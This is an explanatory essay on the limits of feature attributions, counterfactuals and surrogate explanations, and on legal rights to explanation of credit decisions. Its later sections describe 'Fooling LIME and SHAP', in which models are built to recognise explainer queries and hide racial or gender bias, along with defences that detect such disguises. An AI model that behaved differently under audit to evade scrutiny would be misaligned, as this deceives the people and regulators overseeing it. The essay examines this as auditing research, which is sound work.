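To compare this with guessing, suppose a person uses the attribution to decide whether a model is constant or rising near x. *Specificity* is the probability of answering "constant" when that is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of answering "rising" when that is true, in each case for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "rising" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The theorem states that, for every rule that uses only the attribution,

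specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The result holds at every input, whereas the conflict between recourse and robustness that Fokkema and colleagues proved arises only at some.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around x, with some of the baseline outside the range being tested. The second is that the set of possible models includes the bent ones, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size but not of weighted sums. For a weighted sum, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from the baseline average gives its coefficient, unless that distance is zero, as it is for f(x) = x in the table.

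A gradient does distinguish the models in each pair, because it depends only on the model's behavior very close to x. It gives the right answer for small enough changes, but how small they must be depends on how sharply the model curves.

### From worst cases to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues use an average-case calculation and experiments to answer the objection that nobody trains a network to bend in the way the proof requires.

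The calculation uses models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. It gives a probability between 25% and 50% that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope. For example, suppose n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline is split equally between −0.9 and 0.9. The slope at x = 1 is 1, so increasing x raises the output, but the attribution is 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. With the same n and baseline, the signs disagree for about 31% of models when a is drawn at random.

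The stated conditions are too weak for that conclusion. They require the baseline average of xⁿ to be between 0.5 and 1, but the calculation also needs the baseline average of x to be about zero. With n = 2 and the single point 0.87 as the baseline, the stated conditions hold and the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The proposition is still a useful example of failure in very simple models, but it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in general.

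The experiments are more relevant to the objection. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's outputs. They then checked how well the attributions answered two questions:

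- Does increasing the feature give a higher average output than decreasing it?
- Does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing. Results were similar when the researchers varied the features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

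The results for tables are good evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. The image results are less informative about ordinary use, because each feature was a single pixel and people normally look at whole regions of these maps. The test also suits gradients and LIME better than SHAP, because they describe a model's behaviour near the input, while SHAP compares the input with a population. A defender of SHAP can fairly say that it is a correct method for a different question.

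That defence doesn't help people who use SHAP to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. This inference is unsafe, even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a criterion that is either on or off, since its proof needs a feature with more than a few values. If a criterion improves the result by 0.1 by itself but worsens it by 0.1 when a second criterion is also in force, its Shapley value is (0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.

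### Querying for the answer itself

The researchers' alternative is to define the question exactly and then query the model to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. They make n queries at random points in that range and answer "yes" if they see a change. If the output can never change by more than L for each unit of the input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a test can have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

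1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The limit L rules out narrow spikes. A change as large as ε must spread over a certain share of the range, so random queries will eventually find it. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sensitivity of 92% after five queries.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features with the same limits, a test with over 90% sensitivity needs roughly 20,000 queries, because the share of points that reveal the change may be as small as one in 10,000. It has also been proved that no test can do much better in the worst case.

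Direct querying requires knowing L, which no finite number of queries can establish, because the model's output may spike between the points tried. The perfect specificity also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. But for a question such as whether a 5% higher income would raise an applicant's score, a few direct queries take less computation than a SHAP calculation and are more relevant.

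### Explanations that barely narrow the possibilities

Günther and colleagues give a formal test of whether people know more about a model after reading an explanation. The test covers counterfactuals and anchors as well as attributions. The latest version of their paper, retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, defines an explanation as informative if it restricts how the models that remain plausible can behave. The September 2025 version measures this by the complexity of the set of remaining models.

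Suppose someone knows only that a model belongs to a set F, such as all decision trees of depth three. When they learn the model's output at x₀, they can rule out any model in F that gives a different output. When they learn the explanation, they can also rule out any remaining model for which the explanation would be incorrect. An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one remaining model, and *informative* if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of remaining models.

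To measure the *Rademacher complexity* of a set, draw n random inputs, flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and see how well the best model in the set matches those labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. Take two different inputs and models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The set of all such models has a complexity of 1, because some model matches any pair of labels. The set of constant models has a complexity of ½, since a constant can match two equal labels but gains nothing when they differ. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because its agreement with random labels averages out to nothing.

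This definition excludes explanations that are true but useless. For example, a lender could explain a score of 0.2 by repeating that the score was 0.2, which is perfectly faithful but rules nothing out.

The results depend on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader also knows that |
|---|---|---|
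| Gradient | Differentiable | Its slopes and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable | Its output can't change faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree | The tree is shallow |
| Anchor | A decision tree | The tree is shallow |

The proof for gradients also works by bending a model. It starts with the model that best matches the coin flips and bends it in a tiny region around x₀ until its gradient at x₀ equals the reported one. If the region contains none of the n random inputs, the bent model matches the coin flips as well as before, so the complexity of the set hasn't fallen. This works even for models that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep ripples. It doesn't work for exactly linear models, because the output and gradient at one point determine the whole model.

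A similar freedom explains the results for trees. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions in 5% of cases, and in a deep enough tree the exceptions can fall wherever necessary to match the coin flips. This argument wouldn't apply to an anchor without exceptions, which would determine the decision for a whole region. SHAP gives one number per feature, each calculated from average outputs, and a deep tree can match all those numbers and still behave almost arbitrarily at any n other points.

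Günther and colleagues distinguish the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input that gets a different decision, from a counterfactual that a search happened to find. If a counterfactual is the nearest, every closer input gets the original decision, which rules out many models. The negative result therefore has to concern counterfactuals that may not be the nearest, which are the kind practical searches return.

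One can object that Rademacher complexity gives no weight to a single point. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Knowing this is valuable to the applicant, even if it barely narrows the set of possible models.

The reply is that the applicant will probably end up earning £45,200 or £46,000, not exactly £45,000. If the model could be any differentiable function, approval at £45,000 does not guarantee approval at those incomes. A known limit on how fast the score can change makes it possible to guarantee approval at nearby incomes. Suppose the score at £45,000 is 0.65, the threshold is 0.6, and the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per £1,000 of income. Everyone within £500 of that income, with the same other features, will get the loan.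 This reply works for advice about the future, but it has less force for someone who only wants to know whether correcting a wrong entry would have reversed a past decision, because that question concerns just one point.

The positive results are also modest. Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, so a SHAP explanation of a shallow tree may still reveal very little.

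A provider can strengthen an explanation by attesting that it holds throughout a region around the applicant, instead of disclosing facts about the whole model. An outsider would have trouble checking such a claim. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor or a group of users needs in order to check a collection of decisions and their explanations for consistency. The number can be large because only decisions inside the region can contradict the explanation. If the region contains one applicant in a million, an auditor who relies on real applicants needs about a million of them to expect a single relevant case.

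### How many queries an explanation needs

An earlier section gave bounds on how many queries are enough for LIME. A different kind of argument gives a minimum number of queries that every explainer needs.

Suppose a picture has 60 segments and a classifier relies on 5 of them. There are 5,461,512 possible sets of 5, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 5,461,512, or about 22.4 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) If each query supplies at most half a bit, the explainer needs at least 45 queries, whatever masks they choose and however they analyse the results.

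Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, a preprint, derive limits of this kind by treating the explanation as a message and the queries as a noisy channel that carries it. They assume that each output is a weighted sum of the segments kept, plus random noise from a normal distribution. A query then supplies

½ · log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the score across the possible explanations, for the mask in question. The half bit in the example is an assumption that corresponds to V = σ², and the minimum number of queries depends heavily on it:

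| V/σ² | Bits per query | Minimum queries for 5 segments among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | about 3,100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 15 | 2 | 12 |
| 1,023 | 5 | 5 |

Estimating every coefficient takes more information than finding the few that matter. For 60 coefficients, each estimated to a resolution of a tenth of its maximum size, the formula gives about 199 bits, or about 400 queries if each query provides half a bit. This is one reason a method that estimates every coefficient, such as KernelSHAP, needs more queries than one that looks only for the few that matter.

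If the model is exactly linear and has no noise, one query can supply unlimited information, so the bound no longer applies. For example, suppose the explainer knows that segment j adds exactly 2ʲ to the score if it is relevant and nothing otherwise. A single query that keeps every segment then returns a sum whose binary digits identify the relevant segments.

Most models are not linear, and Karakaya and Ercetin count the difference between the model and a linear surrogate as noise too. They justify this by saying it gives a lower bound on the information a query can supply, but proving that explainers need many queries requires an upper bound. Unlike noise, the difference is also the same each time a query is repeated, so a better method may be able to learn from it. For example, no linear surrogate fits the loan model, but four queries about income and debt are enough to recover its whole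 formula.

The paper's proofs are best read as sketches. One step drops a term that can't be negative from a sum and treats the rest as an upper bound, although dropping the term can make the sum smaller. This gap is easy to close for a real explainer. The dropped term measures how much the choice of masks reveals about the explanation beyond what the earlier answers reveal, and it is zero if the explainer doesn't already know the explanation. The proofs also rely on a theorem about discrete channels, but the outputs here are continuous.

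The paper concludes that the probability of error approaches 1 when the queries supply too little information. A weaker conclusion follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result, and doesn't depend on these proofs. Someone who has I bits of information about which of N equally likely sets is correct is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N. For the picture with 60 segments, this lower bound is about 51% after 20 queries at half a bit each.

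In a simulation with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, an exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. A lasso like the one LIME uses needed more, and ordinary regression needed the most. The limit is therefore a minimum, and common methods need more queries than that.

Another experiment varied the number of segments in one photograph while keeping the number of queries at 300. The explanation was accurate with far fewer than 150 segments, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number approached 300. With 300 segments, a regression has as many unknowns as observations, so the drop may reflect the method as much as any limit on the information that 300 queries can provide. Similarly, two linear methods kept making mistakes in a test on a nonlinear model without noise, where a method that fits interactions might have succeeded.

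The argument is still useful as a rough check on a query budget. ContextCite used 32 queries for an article of 98 sentences. Identifying exactly which 4 of the 98 sentences are relevant takes about 21.8 bits of information, so each query would have to supply at least 0.68 bits on average. That is plausible when a few sentences have large effects, but less so when the effects are small compared with the noise.

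### No surrogate fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight explanation methods all fit a linear surrogate to the model in some neighbourhood. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Some, such as LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's, while others, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, compare the gradients.

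Let G be the set of surrogates that a method can choose from, and let ℓ(f, g, x) be the error of surrogate g at input x. The distance between the model and this set is the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate can achieve:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

According to the theorem, however well a surrogate in G fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because every surrogate in G has, by definition, a worst-case error of at least d(f, G), and the second neighbourhood can be any that includes the input where that error occurs.

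In the loan model, the bonus for having both adequate income and low debt makes every linear surrogate wrong by at least 0.3/4 = 0.075 for some combination of income and debt. LIME with equal weights achieves this minimum and is wrong by exactly 0.075 for all four combinations. With a very narrow kernel, the surrogate is exact for the refused applicant but wrong by 0.3 for the reference case. Which surrogate is better depends on whether the reader wants to know about the applicant or about everyone.

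The theorem would be a weak objection to an explanation that states its neighbourhood, because the failure may occur on inputs that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is pointless until someone has specified the neighbourhood, but they don't use the theorem to reject any method. They also recommend holding back some queries to test the surrogate, which they say LIME's implementations don't do.

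The exception is a model that is in G, since d(f, G) is then zero. The rival lender's score, 0.2 + 0.45a + 0.25b, is a weighted sum, so one linear explanation is correct for all its applicants. Han and colleagues use such cases to choose between methods. If a surrogate can match the model exactly, a method should be able to find that surrogate.

Another option is to enlarge G by allowing interactions, as SPEX does. With a term that combines income and debt, the surrogate matches the original loan formula exactly. But for a large model, a surrogate that fits everywhere may be as hard to understand as the model itself.

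### What more queries would fix

A lender that runs a million queries to compute one set of SHAP values has dealt only with the limit that Karakaya and Ercetin describe. The other three results apply even to explanations computed exactly. An exact SHAP value can have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small change, a counterfactual can leave the decisions at incomes on either side of it unknown, and a surrogate computed exactly for one applicant can be wrong about the next.

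Bilodeau and colleagues find that the explanation fails at the very input it explains, whereas Han and colleagues guarantee only that it fails somewhere. According to Günther and colleagues, the same explanation can be informative to a reader who knows that the model is smooth and uninformative to one who doesn't.

In each case, the difficulty comes from using a short explanation to distinguish between many possible models, as with the two lenders that had the same Shapley values. The difficulty is smaller when the possible models are simple, and Günther and colleagues conjecture that if every decision a model makes has a useful local explanation, the model must already be simple.

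These limits don't prevent someone from learning about a model by querying it, and they don't apply to a complete table of outputs, like the one for the loan model. But the table for a model with 60 yes-or-no inputs would have more than a quintillion rows, so the explainer has to decide which questions are worth using queries to answer.

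## When the explainer has an interest in the decision

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and the score it sent her indicated a very good credit standing. It argued that trade secret protection allowed it to say no more.

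The methods described so far assume that the explainer wants to find out what the model does. In this case, the explanation came from the company whose assessment the customer was disputing.

### What the law requires

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told her too little, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act. Her challenge reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

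The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Producing one requires running the model again on changed data, or a formula simple enough to work out by hand. The Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation and did not specify which differences a company must report. The lender in the loan example could truthfully tell the refused applicant that an adequate income alone would have left the decision unchanged, and omit that an adequate income and low debt together would have reversed it.

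The GDPR's protections apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, so an agency can't avoid these duties by leaving the final refusal to its client.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone, when an organization bases them on the output of certain high-risk systems. If the person considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The duty falls on the organization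 that used the system, and that organization may have bought the scores and know little about the model.

It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. For systems such as credit scoring, the amendment postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The postponed provisions are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation appears to have started on time. But a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

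In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but this didn't change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

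The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Take the rival lender from earlier, with the score 0.2 + 0.45a + 0.25b and a threshold of 0.6. People who only just pass have an adequate income and high debt, so the refused applicant falls 0.45 short of them on income and 0 on debt. Suppose 20% of all applicants have an adequate income and 80% have low debt. The refused applicant then falls 0.09 short of the average for all applicants on income and 0.20 short on debt. The lender could therefore give debt as the main reason, although low debt alone would not have got the applicant the loan.

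### Choosing among correct explanations

That lender would only have to choose the comparison that suits it, without lying or changing its model. The original lender could do the same with Shapley values. The table gives the exact values for the refused applicant with four baselines, and employment gets zero with all of them.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income, low debt | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
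| Adequate income, high debt | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Inadequate income, low debt | 0.3 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Inadequate income, high debt | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the lender wanted to avoid questions about how it treats people on low incomes, it could use the third baseline and report that debt accounted for the whole difference. An applicant who received the numbers could see the problem only if they also knew the baseline.

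The lender can also choose the neighbourhood, and that choice moved LIME's coefficient for income between 0.30 and 0.45. Even with fixed settings, it can run LIME several times and keep the result it likes best. In the earlier example with only three queries, one of the three possible selections made debt look more important than income. If all three are equally likely, a lender would need three attempts on average to get that result, and every number it published would still be a genuine output of the method.

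### The argument against relying on such explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these problems make post-hoc explanations unsuitable for achieving the law's objectives. The paper distinguishes *cooperative* contexts, such as debugging a model or scientific research, from *adversarial* ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests.

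Legal disputes about explanations are mostly adversarial. A bank that refuses a loan expects the applicant to use its explanation to challenge the refusal. Their interests partly overlap, because the bank loses business when a mistake in a file makes it refuse a good customer. But this overlap doesn't help an applicant who suspects discrimination, which is Bordt and colleagues' example.

A company with an interest in a decision has no incentive to explain its model truthfully, and it benefits from making the decision hard to contest. Penalties for false explanations could change that, but only if someone can detect the falsehoods. They also wouldn't apply to a company that chooses a convenient baseline, because it hasn't said anything false.

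**Many local post-hoc explanations can fit the same decision, so the company can choose among them.** An outsider can't tell why it chose the one it did. A regulator could limit this choice by fixing the method, baseline and neighbourhood in advance. In the loan example, a rule that the baseline must be an approved applicant would leave only the first row of the table. Real lenders approve many kinds of people, so the rule would have to be more detailed, perhaps requiring an average over all approved applicants. It would also have to suit the explanation's purpose, since a good explanation for detecting discrimination may be poor advice for an applicant. The company would still control the model, and could design it to look harmless under the prescribed method.

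**Testing the explanations doesn't solve the problem.** Bordt and colleagues say that an outsider can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decisions, and that more often the explanation is redundant because it is better to test the decisions directly. This argument is persuasive for a regulator, who can change the race on an application and see whether the decision changes, but less so for an individual. Finding a counterfactual may take thousands of queries, but checking one takes a single query, so an explanation can be useful as a claim to test even if nobody trusts the company that made it.

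Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to leave a company any discretion, it should prohibit the use of black-box models for the decision and require models that people can interpret directly. Their argument is strong against accepting an untested explanation as proof that a decision was fair. It is weaker when a court can test what the company says. (They were writing about a draft of the AI Act that, on their reading, contained no general duty to explain, so they could not take account of Article 86.)

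### Models that mislead an honest explainer

So far, the company has chosen among accurate descriptions of its model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the company could also build a model that misleads explainers who choose their own settings and use them honestly.

LIME and SHAP explain a model mainly from its outputs on artificial inputs, many of which are unlike any real case. Researchers have built models that made biased decisions on real cases but responded to artificial inputs as if they relied on something harmless, so the explanations described the harmless behaviour.

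They used three datasets:

- records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with predictions of whether they would reoffend,
- social and crime statistics for 1,994 communities in the United States,
- records of about 1,000 German loan applicants.

The underlying biased models relied only on race for the first two datasets and only on gender for the third. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify the sensitive feature as important in any test case. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), they report that on the defendants' data, the disguised models shifted LIME's attribution from race to an irrelevant feature 100% of the time, while their real decisions matched the biased model's.

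The experiments are good evidence that a harmless-looking explanation doesn't prove a model harmless, but not that any company has disguised a biased model this way. The models were also much cruder than a real one would be, since few companies would decide by race alone. A model with a small bias among many legitimate factors might be easier to disguise, or its bias might be hard to find even without a disguise.

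SHAP was harder to mislead without side effects. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) later repeated the experiment. Models disguised against LIME made the same decision as the biased model in at least 99% of real cases. Models disguised against SHAP did so in 91% to 99% of real cases on the two American datasets and 83% on the German one. In the other cases, a real person received the harmless model's decision.

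### Counterfactuals can hide a difference too

The 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues also describes a way to mislead people who audit a model's counterfactuals. An auditor might compare how much two groups have to change to get a better decision. The researchers trained networks that looked fair by this measure, but the search found a much nearer counterfactual after a small change to the input. A dishonest owner could make that change only for a favoured group.

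The table shows the average distance to the counterfactual for the data on American communities, using four search methods.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| A version that changes fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Search guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
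| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With Wachter and colleagues' method, an auditor would see a difference of about 1% between the groups' average changes, but the owner could make the favoured group's changes 20 times smaller. A test of accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the networks' accuracy was within one percentage point of that of networks trained normally. The problem was harder to hide with DiCE, a method that returns a varied set of counterfactuals, because the protected group's average change was already 16% larger than the other group's, which might make an auditor suspicious.

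These searches move in small steps and stop when no small step improves the result, so a different starting point can lead to a different counterfactual. The distant ones may all be valid, but they aren't the nearest. An auditor who can query the model could run another kind of search, and finding one nearer counterfactual would disprove a claim that the company's was the nearest.

Each case in this dataset is a community, not a person, so the distances don't measure how hard the advice would be for anyone to follow. The experiment shows only that equal average distances don't prove equal treatment.

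### How well the defences work

A model that treats artificial queries differently from real cases can give itself away by doing so. Carmichael and Scheirer designed a defence based on this:

1. The auditor collects a sample of real cases and the model's decisions on them.
2. The auditor makes the queries that LIME or SHAP would make.
3. For each query, the program finds the most similar real cases and checks whether the model decided them in the same way.
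4. If the model's answers to the queries fit their neighbours much worse than its answers to other real cases do, the program reports a disguise.
5. To produce an explanation anyway, the program discards the suspicious queries and makes new ones.

They tested this on the same three datasets, with five disguised models for LIME and five for SHAP. With SHAP, the honest models had suspicion scores of at most 0.00 and the disguised ones at least 0.12. With LIME, the scores nearly overlapped, with an honest model as high as 0.11 and a disguised one as low as 0.12. LIME's queries are so unusual that even an honest model's answers to them can look suspicious.

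The program can therefore separate all the honest models from the disguised ones, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers could find that range because they knew which models were disguised. An auditor would have to choose a threshold without knowing this, and a slightly wrong choice would miss a dishonest company or accuse an honest one.

On the defendants' data, the corrected explanations identified the features the model really used about as well as LIME did when there was no disguise. But the researchers tested only the one known kind of disguise, and a company that knew about the defence might design another. The defence also requires a sample of real cases and permission to make many queries. In the tests, results became stable at about 1,000 artificial queries per case.

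Another approach is to make the queries more realistic, so that the model can less easily distinguish them from real inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three such methods that reduce the effect of the disguise, though one needs an expert to write rules about which inputs are possible.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried combining LIME and SHAP. They first repeated the experiment on the defendants' data and got nearly the same results. The explanations became more misleading as the models got better at distinguishing queries from real cases. LIME worked well until the models were fairly good at this and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail earlier but more gradually. Chauhan and colleagues therefore multiplied the two methods' numbers for each feature, hoping to get the advantages of both.

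The combination began to fail at about the same point as LIME but declined more slowly. This is only weak evidence that it is safer, because the models were disguised against LIME or SHAP separately, and nobody had tried to disguise one against the combination. The researchers acknowledge that they could not make a fair comparison.

The product is also hard to interpret. For the refused loan applicant, both methods can give −0.45 for income and −0.25 for debt. Multiplying the two methods' values for each feature gives about +0.20 for income and +0.06 for debt. These products no longer show that both features lowered the score, and they make income look more than three times as important as debt. The paper describes SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, which would avoid the sign problem, but they can be negative.

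### What an auditor can check with explanations alone

Outsiders often can't query a company's model. They may have only the decisions and explanations that people received, perhaps pooled by a consumer group. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study what an auditor can learn from such a collection.

They treat an explanation as having two parts, a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that should predict the model's decisions in that region. In "We refuse everyone with an inadequate income", the region is everyone with an inadequate income and the rule is refusal. Anchors have this form. LIME and gradients imply something similar, with a linear rule. Shapley values don't come with a region or a rule, so an auditor can't check them this way.

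If f is the model and x an applicant, the explanation's error is

L(x) = the probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′), for a random person x′ in R

The auditor wants to know what share of explanations have an error of at least γ, a limit chosen in advance. How hard this is to find out depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

To measure an explanation's error, the auditor needs several other people from its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditor and almost any population with at least one continuous feature, there are a model and a set of explanations that will defeat the auditor if the number of cases is no more than

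c / (ε · λ^(1 − kε))

where ε is the larger of the two margins of error the auditor allows, and c and k are constants. With this many cases or fewer, the auditor's estimate falls outside the margins at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the number grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

They also describe an auditor who succeeds with enough data. This auditor splits the cases into two groups and uses the people in one group to check the explanations given to the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of cases that is enough is

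1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the margin allowed on the limit γ and ε₂ is the margin allowed on the final share. Suppose γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1. If every region contains at least a quarter of the population, the formula gives about 40,000 cases. If a region may contain only one person in a million, it gives about 10 billion.

Such small regions are easy to produce. Suppose a lender's explanation covers only people similar to the applicant on ten unrelated features, and a tenth of the population is similar on each. The region then contains one person in 10 billion, so the applicant is probably the only person in it.

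A company might avoid this by giving explanations with larger regions, but for some models those explanations would be inaccurate. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region, it is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features (about one person in 1.2 billion with 20 features).

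The lower bound shows only that some models and explanations defeat any auditor, and the spheres are an artificial case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be both useful and possible to audit for tables with few features. They argue that the regions are usually far too small for this in high-dimensional data such as images.

An explanation could pass this audit and still be unfair to the applicant. For example, "We refuse everyone with high debt" is true of the loan model, but it doesn't mention income.

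### What queries add

The auditor in these proofs has to wait for real people to appear in a region. An auditor who can query the model can submit inputs from that region instead, so the region's size no longer matters. By a standard bound, 738 random queries are enough to estimate one explanation's error to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability. The estimate holds only if the queries resemble the people who might really be in the region and the model treats them as it treats real applicants.

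Disguised models break the second condition. An auditor can make disguise harder by starting from real records and changing as little as possible. If a model decides by race, two applications that differ only in race should get different decisions, as long as both look real. A disguised model that treated them as artificial would also risk misjudging genuine applicants with similar records. This test doesn't use LIME or SHAP, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly.

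Queries can't show that the model answering them is the one that made the disputed decision. The company may have updated it since then, or may have connected the auditor to a different one. More access reduces these doubts:

| What the outsider has | What they can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | Whether the two contradict each other | Whether a consistent explanation is true |
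| Many decisions and explanations | Whether explanations with large regions fit other people's decisions | Explanations with small regions, and Shapley values |
| Permission to query the model | Whether a stated counterfactual works, and whether changing one fact changes the decision | Whether this is the model that made the decision, and whether it recognizes queries |
| A stored copy of the system, the original input and a log of past decisions | What the system decides on the original input and on altered versions of it | Why the model learned to behave this way |
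| The model's internals and training data as well | Whether it has a component for recognizing queries, and where a bias may have come from | How a large network reaches its answers, which may stay unclear even then |

The fourth row should be enough for most disputes about a single decision. An auditor can test whether the copy is genuine by running it on logged cases. If a substitute would have decided at least 1% of past cases differently, running it on 300 randomly chosen cases gives a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. The test also depends on a reliable log, which the auditor can check by comparing some entries with the letters that applicants received at the time. With a language model, the auditor would have to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs.

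Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly argue that groups of users can't guarantee that a model is trustworthy from its decisions and explanations alone. They say a third-party auditor needs more access to the model, but leave open exactly what kind.

The customer in the Austrian dispute could already see that a very good credit standing didn't fit with a refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court's expert proposed giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could verify these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose a false account if she had the formula and it used only a few factors, but without the formula she would be in the same position as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's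 auditor.

The Court of Justice did not say that she must receive all this. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she was sent, the agency has to explain how it reached the actual result. If the agency claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.
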